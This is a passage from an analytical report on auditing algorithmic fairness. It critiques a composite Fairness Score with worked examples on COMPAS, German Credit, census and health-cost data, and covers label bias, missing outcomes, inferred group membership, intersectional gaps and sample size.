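| Version of the score | Original data | Rebalanced by sex |
|---|---|---|
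| As published | 0.896 | 0.914 |
| Ratio turned upside down | 0.892 | 0.914 |
| Average odds difference left out | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Average odds difference with absolute gaps | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| The three prediction metrics only | 0.896 | 0.888 |
| TPR and FPR gaps only | 0.894 | 0.866 |

Rebalancing improves the score in the first four versions and worsens it in the last two. The rebalanced model passes only in the first three. The original model fails in all six, but whether the rebalanced model passes depends on which version the auditor uses.

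Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain why a formula can't settle the matter. They compare fairness to socioeconomic status, which researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things like income and education. Choosing what to infer it from involves assumptions. Fairness is harder still because people disagree about what it is. On their account, ProPublica and Northpointe held different values rather than proposing rival measurements of one thing, and the mathematics made that difficult to see for the defendants most affected.

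They also propose tests for measurements, including convergent validity, meaning that a measurement agrees with other measurements of the same concept. The Fairness Score and the error-rate gaps disagreed on German Credit, so the score fails this test if fairness means equal error rates. If fairness means equal labels, the score does better but hardly tests the model.

Another test, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach's example is the models that many American school districts use to score teachers by changes in their students' test results. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. Districts used such scores to decide whether teachers kept their jobs, and schools responded by manipulating the scores and teaching to the test.

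The OECD handbook is more tolerant of composites. It accepts that there is no objective way to choose weights and argues that a composite can still be valid if its construction is transparent. But it treats composites as a way to start a discussion, whereas a buyer relies on a certificate to avoid that discussion.

### Choosing the metric, the groups or the data

Companies have reasons to want a high score. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) compare manipulating fairness results to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. A developer can add or drop protected attributes while keeping the same metric, or try different metrics on the same attribute until one gives a favourable result.

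Meding and Hagendorff demonstrated how to search for a favorable metric, using a model that predicts how much medical care Americans use. For race, 4 of 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and the other 8 indicated bias against black people. For widowhood, the split was 2 to 10. These counts ignore the size of each gap, so some of the disagreements may be trivial. Still, a company could support either conclusion by choosing which metric to publish.

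Averaging makes manipulation easier in one respect, although it was meant to remove the temptation to choose a favorable metric. A developer can raise the score by adding a metric that is close to its ideal value, even if that metric alone would not show the system to be fair. Adding a sixth metric with a perfect value to the original German Credit assessment would raise the score from 0.896 to 0.905, and the procedure allows auditors to use other metrics.

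A developer can also keep the same metric and change how the auditor applies it. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained 61,440 versions of a model that predicts whether Americans have public health insurance. They evaluated each version in 28 ways, varying only how they grouped people by race, whether they left out some racial groups, and which part of the population they tested. The metric was the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, which runs from 0 to 1. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest results were at least 0.9 apart. One typical model had a gap of 0.638 under the researchers' standard evaluation and 0 under another.

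Tiny racial groups probably account for much of that spread, because a rate based on a handful of people can easily be 0 or 1. Results from real audits should vary less. But Simson and colleagues warn that comparing the majority with everyone else combined can mask worse treatment of particular minorities. The 2022 census experiment made this kind of comparison, between white people and "other than White".

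The data are another weak point. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines a company that knows its model is unfair and gives the auditor a sample selected to make the fairness metric look good. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a manipulation that is possible even with an honest sample, in which a company changes its model after the audit without changing its answers on the audited cases. Larger audits and tighter tolerances reduce the unfairness a company can introduce this way, but do not eliminate it.

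Meding and Hagendorff recommend that researchers justify and register their metrics and attributes before seeing any results. The TEC standard partly does this, since the assessor picks the metrics and limits before running the bias tests. But a developer can still test the system privately beforehand and argue for the metrics it passes. Simson and colleagues instead suggest that an evaluator run all the plausible evaluations and report the whole range of results, so that a developer has much less to gain from arguing for a particular evaluation.

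### Do the details make up for the average?

Defenders of the score can reply that it comes with more detailed information. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the Bias Index and the Fairness Score together give a view of each attribute and of the whole system that individual metrics may not make obvious. The 2022 procedure also has the auditor plot every metric against a tolerance band before calculating either one.

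The detailed results expose the failures described here. A reader who sees an index of 0.15 for caste will not be misled by an overall score of 0.913. The rebalanced German Credit model has an acceptable Bias Index, but its FPR gap of 0.167 is well outside the ±0.10 band.

However, this defence makes the score largely redundant. If every metric is within 0.10 of its ideal value, the root mean square of the deviations cannot exceed 0.10, so every Bias Index passes and the Fairness Score is at least 0.90. Under the paper's suggested limits, a system that passes on every metric therefore also passes on the score, and the score can change the verdict only by passing a system that failed on some metric.

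Publishing the details also doesn't ensure that people use them, even when those people are researchers with every metric available. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* reports the larger FPR gap in the same table as the higher score, and still treats the bias as dealt with. Arthur and colleagues report gaps of 0.217 and 0.148 for the census model, call them acceptable, and conclude from the index and the score that their classifier is fairer overall.

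## Are the recorded outcomes and base rates reliable enough?

Every error rate in the COMPAS dispute and in the Fairness Score comes from comparing a prediction with a label, the recorded outcome. In the COMPAS data the label was a new arrest within two years, although a court wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime. The impossibility theorems hold for any set of labels, right or wrong, so they can't be used to detect this problem.

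### When the labels are wrong

Suppose that 40% of people in each of two groups, C and D, commit an offence. Police arrest 75% of the offenders in group C, 50% of those in group D, and nobody else. The arrest records then show base rates of 30% for C and 20% for D, although both groups offend at the same rate.

Now compare two models, one that predicts offending perfectly and one that predicts arrest perfectly. A "positive" is a prediction of offending.

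| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect predictor of offending** | | |
| People flagged | 400 | 400 |
| FPR, checked against arrests | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| PPV, checked against arrests | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| **Perfect predictor of arrest** | | |
| People flagged | 300 | 200 |
| FPR, checked against arrests | 0 | 0 |
| TPR, checked against true offending | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first model makes no mistakes, but it appears to make many when judged against arrest records. In group C, 700 people have no arrest, and 100 of them are offenders whom the police missed. The model flags those 100, so its apparent FPR is 100 / 700, or about 0.14. In group D, it is 200 / 800, or 0.25. An auditor with only the arrest records would conclude that the model is harsher on group D, which the police patrol less heavily.

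The second model predicts whom the police arrest. Measured against arrest records, it scores 1.00 on the three prediction metrics of the Fairness Score, while the first model scores 0.93. Measured against true offending, the first model would score 1.00 and the second would fail with 0.84. If police arrested only 35% of offenders in group D, even the first model, which predicts offending perfectly, would score below 0.90 on the arrest records.

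Missed offences distort some metrics more than others. If the police are as likely to miss a flagged offender as an unflagged one, the recorded TPR equals the true TPR. Under the same condition, the recorded PPV equals the true PPV multiplied by the share of offenders arrested, and the recorded FPR is a mixture of the true FPR and TPR. But the condition can easily fail. For example, a parole officer who watches high-risk people more closely will catch more of their offences, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is.

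A larger test set doesn't help, because the confidence interval that a tool like Nishpaksh reports only narrows around the wrong value.

### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how many wrong labels it would take to overturn a finding about COMPAS. They assumed that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. To keep the mathematics simple, they treated the records for black defendants as correct and ruled out false arrests. They then calculated the best and worst cases for each metric, depending on whether COMPAS had rated the hidden reoffenders high or low risk.

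If 12% of the white defendants were hidden reoffenders, both races would have reoffended at the same rate. Applied to ProPublica's figures, the formulas give these ranges:

| | Black defendants | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, possible true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.05–0.29 |
| False-negative rate | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.37–0.60 |
| PPV | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59–0.94 |

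ProPublica's finding holds whichever white defendants were the hidden reoffenders, because white defendants as a group still have a lower FPR and a higher false-negative rate than black defendants. Northpointe's finding is less robust, since the true PPV for white defendants could be far higher than for black defendants.

This tool's error rates would still be unequal if the groups reoffended at the same rate, and in most of the scenarios the disparity would get worse. People sometimes treat the disparity as a by-product of unequal base rates.

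Calibration is even more sensitive to unrecorded reoffending. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration by race, but 20 hidden reoffenders among more than 2,000 white defendants could be enough to make it fail, if all 20 had a score of 8. If they were spread more evenly over the scores, 30 would be enough. The same method can also show that a tool's apparent bias might be due to missing records. Fogliato and two co-authors built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but this apparent bias could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had gone unrecorded.

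For drug crime, it is reasonable to assume that most offenders missing from arrest records are white. Fogliato and two co-authors cite survey evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, while black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug crimes. For this reason, people who test risk tools often use arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

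Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked whether arrests for violent crime are a better proxy for offending. They studied about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one offender and one victim, that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of the cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), but small for murder and rape.

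Most of the racial gap in arrest rates came from geography. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were black, police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In and around Nashville, where 57% were black, the figure was 54%. Within each place, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. Departments may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they omit crimes that nobody reported.

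The labels are probably wrong in opposite directions for different offences. Drug arrests exaggerate black Americans' share of offending, and arrests for robbery and assault seem to understate it. COMPAS's general label counts any new arrest, so no single correction by race would fix it.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems use to find patients for extra care programmes, which offer help such as dedicated nurses. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, without using race as an input. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for its programme if their risk scores were in the top 3%.

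The score was close to calibrated as a prediction of cost. Among patients with a median score, black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked calibration against cost, the software's own label, would have passed the score.

But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for the programme, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on a black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, partly because poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor. A model that predicts spending accurately therefore underestimates how ill black patients are. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme that replaced healthier white patients with sicker black ones until the gap in illness closed,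 the black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer et al. (2019) also trained new models on the same data, changing only the label. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were black. When it predicted the number of chronic conditions flaring up, 26.7% were. The two models were about equally good at finding ill patients. Changing the label nearly doubled black patients' share of the highest-risk group, a larger effect than many of the threshold adjustments that fairness researchers study.

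Routine checks would probably have missed this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable, well-measured figure. Someone also has to ask whether it is the right figure, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for hospitals, explicitly includes that question.

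The TEC procedure includes a bias-risk questionnaire where such doubts can be recorded, but the answers do not change the labels used to calculate the Fairness Score.

### When the labels are missing

A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. It also affects bail decisions, since a defendant in jail has little chance to reoffend.

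A lender's decisions can erase a difference between groups from its own records. Suppose the lender has been using classifier P, the version with equal PPV and TPR. In both groups, 70% of its borrowers repay, so the base rates in its loan book are identical, although the true rates among applicants are 50% and 30%. Classifier P also approves everyone in the loan book, so an auditor who tested it on those records would find a TPR and FPR of 1 in each group. All five metrics would have their ideal values, and the Fairness Score would be 1.00, compared with 0.78 with complete information.

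A more careful auditor can work out limits on what the missing labels could be. In group A, the lender approved 500 people, of whom 350 repaid, and refused another 500. PPV is 0.70 whatever the refused applicants would have done. The other rates depend on the auditor's assumptions about them:

| Assumption about refused applicants in group A | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41–1 | 0.23–1 |
| They would repay no more often than approved applicants | 0.50–1 | 0.23–0.50 |
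| Between 20% and 40% of them would repay | 0.64–0.78 | 0.27–0.33 |

The first row is nearly useless for comparing groups. Without assumptions, classifier P's TPR in group B could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1, so the auditor could not tell which group had the higher rate. The third row is useful only if there is evidence for the 20% and 40% figures.

The lender could produce that evidence by approving a random sample of refused applicants. If it lent to 50 of the 500 and 15 repaid, the auditor could estimate that between 17% and 43% of the refused applicants would have repaid, which would put the TPR between 0.62 and 0.80. At the lender's usual profit and loss per loan, the experiment would cost about $20,000, and 35 people would default on loans they would not otherwise have had. Kilbertus recommends permanently building some randomness into decisions so that the system keeps collecting data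 on people it would normally turn away.

A model made fair on the recorded cases may still be unfair across the whole population, a problem Kallus and Zhou (2018) call "residual unfairness". The people with recorded outcomes are a selected group, and the selection may have been stricter for some applicants than for others. If a previous loan officer approved only outstanding applicants from group B, the records contain very little information about ordinary ones.

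### Faults in the test datasets

Researchers often test fairness methods on the same few public datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of 558 articles, found that 118 used the Adult census data, 81 used COMPAS and 35 used German Credit. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* demonstrated its score on Adult, German Credit and a dataset on health insurance customers. Nishpaksh's demonstration used COMPAS.

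ProPublica collected criminal records up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow defendants for two full years only if their COMPAS assessment took place by 1 April 2014. It dropped defendants assessed later if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, this left 998 reoffenders in the data who should have been excluded.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
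|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| PPV | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| FPR | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.235 | 0.235 |

The correction does not change the racial gap in FPR, but it widens the gap in PPV from 0.04 to 0.06. In the corrected data, about half of the white defendants rated higher-risk did not reoffend. Northpointe used the same data in its reply and also missed the mistake.

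ProPublica also matched court records to COMPAS scores by name and date of birth, which produced some mismatches, and the data do not clearly indicate who was in jail before trial. Bao and colleagues advise against using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods at all. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts their criticisms but still uses the data, only to compare its method with an earlier one, and warns that no reliable record of true reoffending exists.

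The task in the Adult census dataset is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that this cutoff was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th for black people and the 89th for women. A standard model was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women, mainly because so few women earned more than $50,000 that predicting a lower income was usually correct.

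Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with the original incomes and varied the cutoff from $6,000 to $70,000. The size of the fairness gaps and the accuracy lost by closing them both changed substantially. The census model's Fairness Score of 0.65 therefore depends partly on the choice of $50,000 as the cutoff. At that cutoff, women were 36% as likely as men to have a positive label. A cutoff near the median income of $26,000 would have given a different ratio and so a different score.

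The German Credit records come from a bank in southern Germany and date from 1973 to 1975. They include only people who received loans, so the selective labels problem applies. According to *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the sample has a far higher proportion of bad loans than the bank had, so the shares of good risks in the data, about 72% for men and 64% for women, are not real repayment rates.

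The recorded base rates may not be the rates for men and women, because the dataset combines sex and marital status in one field. One code covers men who were single and women who were married, separated or divorced. The original documentation wrongly treated each code as belonging to one sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* concludes that nobody can recover the applicants' sex from this field, and that experiments claiming to do so are "noisy at best".

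This undermines the 2022 paper's German Credit experiment, which compared men with women. The results still show how the formula behaves, but they are not evidence about how a bank treated women.

The paper concludes that its experiments confirm that the score "correctly assess[es] the bias". Showing this requires data in which the true amount of bias is known, and it is not known for any of these datasets. It would be known in a simulation, because the researcher decides in advance how unfair the simulated lender is. Bao and colleagues recommend simulations for the same reason.

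### When the base rate changes

When a developer withholds its training data, the 2022 procedure requires a "close to unbiased" test set. This is sensible if "unbiased" means that the labels are accurate. If it means that the groups have equal base rates, the requirement changes what the test measures, which is why classifier E's PPV for group B was 0.70 on a balanced test set but only 0.50 among the lender's real applicants.

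Given a base rate p, the formula for PPV is

PPV = (p × TPR) / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

With a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30, the PPV is 0.70 at a base rate of 0.50 and 0.50 at a base rate of 0.30. An auditor who knows the real base rate can therefore calculate the real PPV from the TPR and FPR measured on a balanced test.

This works only if the balanced set contains the same kinds of repayers and non-repayers as the real applicants, in different proportions. Base rates can change in other ways. Suppose group B's applicants receive one of two calibrated scores, 0.80 or 0.20, and the lender approves those with 0.80. Group B's base rate could rise from 0.30 to 0.40 because an auditor adds randomly chosen repayers, or because an advertising campaign attracts more applicants with good credit histories.

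| | Before | More repayers, chosen at random | More high-scoring applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Share approved | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| TPR | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Share repaying at score 0.80 (PPV) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Share repaying at score 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

In the first case, TPR and FPR stay the same and the scores are no longer calibrated. In the second, the scores stay calibrated, but TPR and FPR both rise. The share approved changes in both cases. PPV stays the same in the second case only because everyone the lender approves has the same score. If scores above the threshold varied, PPV could change too.

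The mistake in the COMPAS data is a real example of the first case. Of the 998 extra reoffenders, 62% were rated higher risk, compared with 63% of the other reoffenders. Including them therefore hardly changed the false-negative rate, but it raised PPV by eight points for black defendants and ten for white defendants. The FPR could not change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend.

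The three prediction metrics in the Fairness Score are all calculated from TPR and FPR, so balancing the test set does not distort them if the auditor samples at random from real repayers and non-repayers. The 2022 experiments used training data that was rebalanced partly by generating synthetic records. If an auditor did the same to a test set, nobody could check whether the synthetic applicants resembled the real applicants who were missing.

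Real changes seldom fit either column neatly. Ding and colleagues trained models on census data from one US state, tested them on data from another, and found that both accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen. They also found that fairness gaps were more stable over time than accuracy. This stability is mildly reassuring for a certificate that has to last a year or two, but much less so for a tool that a developer certifies in one region and sells in another.

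### Is a gap in base rates a fact or an injustice?

An auditor may check the labels as thoroughly as possible and still find that group B repays less often than group A. Friedler and colleagues describe the disagreement that follows by distinguishing the construct space, what we want to measure, from the observed space, what we record. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* applies this distinction to COMPAS, where the construct is offending and the observation is arrest. A model with equal TPRs on arrest data is fair only in the observed space.

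Nobody can see the construct directly, so people have to make assumptions about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two opposing worldviews. In the first, the records are a reasonable guide to the truth, and a gap between groups in the data reflects a real difference. In the second, the groups are essentially equal, and any gap comes from how people collected the data or from earlier unfair treatment.

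Which fairness criterion makes sense depends on whether the lender's records are accurate. If they are, calibration and equal PPV are reasonable demands, and statistical parity would force the lender to make bad loans. If the records are wrong and the groups are equally creditworthy, statistical parity is closer to what an accurate lender would do, and the base-rate gap in the Fairness Score's label metrics is a sign of a real problem.

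A third possibility is that the records are accurate and the gap is still unjust. Group B might repay less often because employers have paid its members less for the same work. Changing the labels would then be wrong, because these borrowers would default, and classifier E's extra loans to group B all end in default. Smaller loans or longer repayment terms might help them more than a different threshold would. An auditor with only the lender's data cannot distinguish this case from a gap with an innocent cause.

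Sometimes better measurement settles the question. In the health example, doctors had records of blood pressure, blood sugar and chronic conditions, and these showed that black patients were sicker than their costs suggested. This comparison did not assume that the groups were equal, and black patients had more chronic conditions on average (1.9 against 1.2). No equivalent record exists for rearrest, because the offenders in question are the ones the police never caught. An auditor can test how much hidden offending would overturn a result, as Fogliato and two co-authors did, but needs outside evidence, such as surveys in which people report their own offences, to judge which amount is realistic.

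## Can an auditor identify the groups and test enough people?

Even with accurate outcomes for everyone, an auditor cannot calculate a gap between groups without knowing which group each person belongs to. The Fairness Score formula requires each person to be coded as 1 (privileged) or 0 (unprivileged) for every protected attribute, and it has no term for sampling error. Group labels and large enough samples are hardest to get for the small and disadvantaged groups that a fairness audit most needs to cover.

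### Who records caste, religion or race?

Indian organizations tend to record caste where a rule depends on it, so a private lender has much less reason to ask about it. The constitution allows reservations, which are quotas for disadvantaged groups in areas such as public education. The main official categories are Scheduled Castes (Dalits, whom the caste system ranked lowest), Scheduled Tribes (indigenous peoples, or Adivasis), Other Backward Classes (OBC) and a general category for everyone else. *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* (Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues, 2022) used the category records of candidates in one national engineering entrance exam to study caste.

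Public data on religion is also limited. The census asks every individual their religion, but the government publishes the answers only as totals for sub-districts and larger areas, according to *It's All in the Name* (2020). US law stops lenders from recording race for most loans other than mortgages.

Data-protection law also limits audits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans the use of data on ethnic origin or religion unless the person gives explicit consent or one of a few other exceptions applies. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, added a narrow exception for detecting bias. It lets the provider of a high-risk system use such data if no other data will do, but forbids the provider to share them, so the exception helps an outside auditor little. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 treats caste and religion like other personal data, and an organization generally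 needs consent for a stated purpose to use any of it. The Act exempts statistical work that meets government standards and isn't used in decisions about the individual. A fairness audit might qualify, but the Act doesn't mention audits.

Even when a dataset records people's group, the entry can be wrong. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalized Indian communities. One had found women taking out and repaying loans in the names of male relatives because they expected the credit score to be biased against them. The lender's records would list these women as men, and a test for sex bias would count their repayments as men's. Other interviewees described household surveys in which the male head answered for his wife, and phone accounts that several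 people shared.

Sambasivan and colleagues argue that fairness research assumes conditions that hold better in the West, such as one record for each person, public datasets and an active press. The usual tests look for bias by race and sex, but caste and religion need different treatment. Clues to a person's group also change meaning from place to place. One interviewee said that owning a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks the richest household in a village. About half of Indians had no internet access when the study came out, and people who never reach a system cannot appear in its error rates.

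### Guessing from names and addresses

When a dataset doesn't record people's group, auditors often infer it. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates a person's race from the racial mix of people with the same surname and the racial mix of the area where the person lives. The US consumer finance regulator relied partly on BISG in a car loan case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement.

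Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that this kind of inference generally can't determine the exact size of a gap between groups, however much data the auditor has. For example, an auditor might know how many people from each group applied in two neighbourhoods and how many applications the lender approved, but not whose. The auditor then generally can't calculate each group's approval rate.

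| Neighbourhood | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| South | 20 | 80 | 40 |

In North, at least 50 of the 60 approvals must have gone to group A, because only 10 applicants there belong to group B. In South, group A could have received anywhere from none to 20. Group A therefore received between 50 and 80 approvals for its 110 applicants, and group B received the remaining approvals. At the extremes, the lender approved either 45% of group A and 56% of group B, or 73% of group A and 22% of group B. The approval gap could be anything from −0.10 to 0.51.

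An auditor could get a single figure, 0.14, by assuming that the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood. But the assumption fails if the lender favours one group within a neighbourhood, and the auditor is trying to find out whether it does.

Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 American mortgage applications that included race, so they could check the answers. They hid the race field and used county and income to predict it. Every range contained the true gap, but all were fairly wide and none excluded zero. The public data had no surnames, so the study did not test BISG itself. Better predictors of race narrow the range. In a second study, of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic markers predicted race well enough to give small ranges.

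Indian names give only partial clues to a person's group. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) explains that the last word of a name can't always be treated as the surname, because in some states it is a village, a father's name or a clan. Indian postcodes help less than American ones, since slums and expensive houses often share them. Vahini and colleagues trained models on whole names to separate general-category candidates from the rest. The best model was right 73% of the time, or 75% when it was also given the candidate's state.

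Language models have improved on this in some places. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to sort names into the four official categories. It correctly classified 74% of a sample of land records from Bihar and 57% of a sample of village heads in Rajasthan. For Scheduled Castes, the figures were 97% and 48%. Many Bihari surnames, such as Paswan, indicate a caste, while the Rajasthani names had no consistent markers. Newer models may do better, but they can't recover information that a name doesn't contain.

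An auditor's model that identifies applicants' groups with 75% accuracy can make a large gap in approval rates look much smaller. Suppose a lender approves 70% of general-category applicants and 50% of reserved-category applicants, the two groups are the same size, and the model misclassifies a random quarter of each. The "general" group then appears to have an approval rate of 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65, and the "reserved" group appears to have a rate of 0.55. The measured gap is 0.10 instead of 0.20, just inside the tolerance band that *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* suggests.

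Errors that aren't random can have the opposite effect. BISG tends to misclassify minority applicants in wealthy areas as white. Lenders are more likely to approve these applicants, so leaving them out makes the minority group's approval rate look lower than it is. Studies of mortgage data have found that using inferred race tends to overstate the gap. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) extends the analysis of these errors to false-positive and false-negative rates and gives a way to estimate how large the errors could plausibly be. This is more useful to an auditor than a single corrected figure, which would require information the auditor lacks.

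With language models, an auditor can sometimes avoid the problem by writing test sentences that mention a group. *IndiCASA* (2025) did this and found stereotyping in every model tested, though generally less for religion than for other attributes. Some of Google's Gemma models often refused to respond when a prompt mentioned caste or religion. But a stereotype score doesn't measure how many Dalit applicants a lender turns away.

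### Two groups where there are many

The score's formula compares one privileged group with one unprivileged group. The benchmark in *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a project on bias in language models, covers 136 caste groups and six religions. To use the formula, someone has to merge them into two groups.

Suppose a lender approves 70% of general-category applicants who would repay, 72% of such applicants among OBCs, 55% among Dalits and 50% among Adivasis. Suppose also that the groups' shares of repayers match the population shares that Sambasivan and colleagues report, which are 40% for OBCs, 17% for Dalits and 8% for Adivasis, leaving 35% for everyone else. If the auditor compares the general category with all the others combined, the TPR gap is only 0.05, because the large OBC group raises the combined average. If the auditor groups OBCs with the general category, the gap is 0.18.

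Besides the risk of manipulation, *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* notes that the same person may be privileged in one use of a system and unprivileged in another, so it is hard to write strict rules for choosing the groups. Nishpaksh's demonstration divided defendants into Caucasian and non-Caucasian, and the 2022 census experiment likewise merged every race other than white. In discussing image data, Agarwal and colleagues warn that a label like "non-white" can hide the diversity within a group, which is equally true of tabular data.

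Indian law gives auditors a reason to care about these smaller groups. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), the Supreme Court of India held in 2021, in a case about women, that indirect discrimination by the government is unconstitutional even when unintended. A merged category can hide this kind of discrimination.

### Passing on sex, passing on caste, failing on both

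A system can also treat people with one combination of attributes badly even when its results for each attribute alone look acceptable. In this example, a lender decides on 1,000 applicants who would repay their loans.

| | Would repay | Approved | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-category men | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |
| General-category women | 300 | 225 | 0.75 |
| Scheduled Caste men | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
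| Scheduled Caste women | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

The TPR is 0.75 for men and 0.69 for women, a gap of 0.06. It is 0.75 for the general category and 0.67 for Scheduled Castes, a gap of 0.08. If FPRs are equal throughout, the three-metric Bias Index is 0.04 for sex and 0.05 for caste, and the Fairness Score is 0.95. But half of the Scheduled Caste women who would repay are refused, compared with a quarter of all other applicants who would repay. An auditor who compared these women with general-category men would get an index of 0.16 and a score of 0.84.

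*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case in which a classifier approves all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the classifier approves half of each race and half of each sex, so statistical parity holds perfectly for race and for sex.

The 2022 paper rejects testing combinations of attributes as difficult and describes checking each attribute separately as "practically implementable". This is unconvincing for the paper's own census example, where three two-valued attributes make only eight combinations, which a computer can check in a moment. The difficulty is real with many attributes, since ten two-valued ones make 1,024 full combinations, and an attribute such as income can be divided into groups in endless ways. Kearns and colleagues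 proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of subgroup. The same proof shows that an auditor can search for one with ordinary machine learning methods, which often work in practice.

They tried this on data about 1,994 American communities, with 18 protected attributes, nearly all of them measures of race. One algorithm learned to predict which communities had high violent crime, while another looked for the subgroup with the most unequal FPR and penalized the first for it. The resulting classifiers still predicted better than labeling every community low-crime. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that a follow-up by Kearns and colleagues found that common methods for making models fair often satisfy the constraint for each attribute separately but violate it substantially for combinations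 of attributes.

An auditor cannot demand equality for every conceivable subgroup, because the people a system got wrong are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to groups that protected attributes can define, and they weight each gap by the group's share of the population. A group with 2% of the applicants and a gap of 0.50 has a weighted gap of 0.01. The weighting keeps the amount of data an audit needs manageable, but it gives little protection to very small groups.

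### How many people are enough?

Suppose that a lender's true FPR is 0.30 in both of two groups, and an auditor tests it on n defaulters from each. A rate measured on n people has a variance of p(1 − p) / n, where p is the true rate. The variances of two independent samples add up, so the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[2p(1 − p) / n]

With 100 defaulters in each group, the standard error of the measured gap is √(0.42 / 100) = 0.065. The measured gap will then fall outside ±0.10 about one time in eight, even though the true gap is zero.

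Combining the gaps into an index makes matters worse. A measured gap is as likely to be too high as too low, so its errors cancel out over many audits. Its square is never negative, so errors in either direction increase it. On average,

measured gap² = true gap² + SE²

If each group has n repayers and n defaulters, with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30, a lender with no gaps has an average squared index of 0.35 / n on the three prediction metrics. The table shows the results for such a lender, using the normal approximation.

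| Repayers and defaulters in each group | Chance that the FPR gap exceeds 0.10 | Root mean square of the Bias Index | Chance that the index exceeds 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of each | 40% | 0.108 | 42% |
| 100 of each | 12% | 0.059 | 6% |
| 300 of each | 0.8% | 0.034 | under 0.1% |

With 30 of each, the typical index of a perfectly equal lender is over the limit. Testing more attributes on equally small groups would not help, because the Fairness Score would settle near 0.89, a failing score. Small tests can also pass unfair systems. If the true FPRs were 0.20 and 0.40, the true score would be 0.87, but a test with 30 of each would pass the lender more than one time in five.

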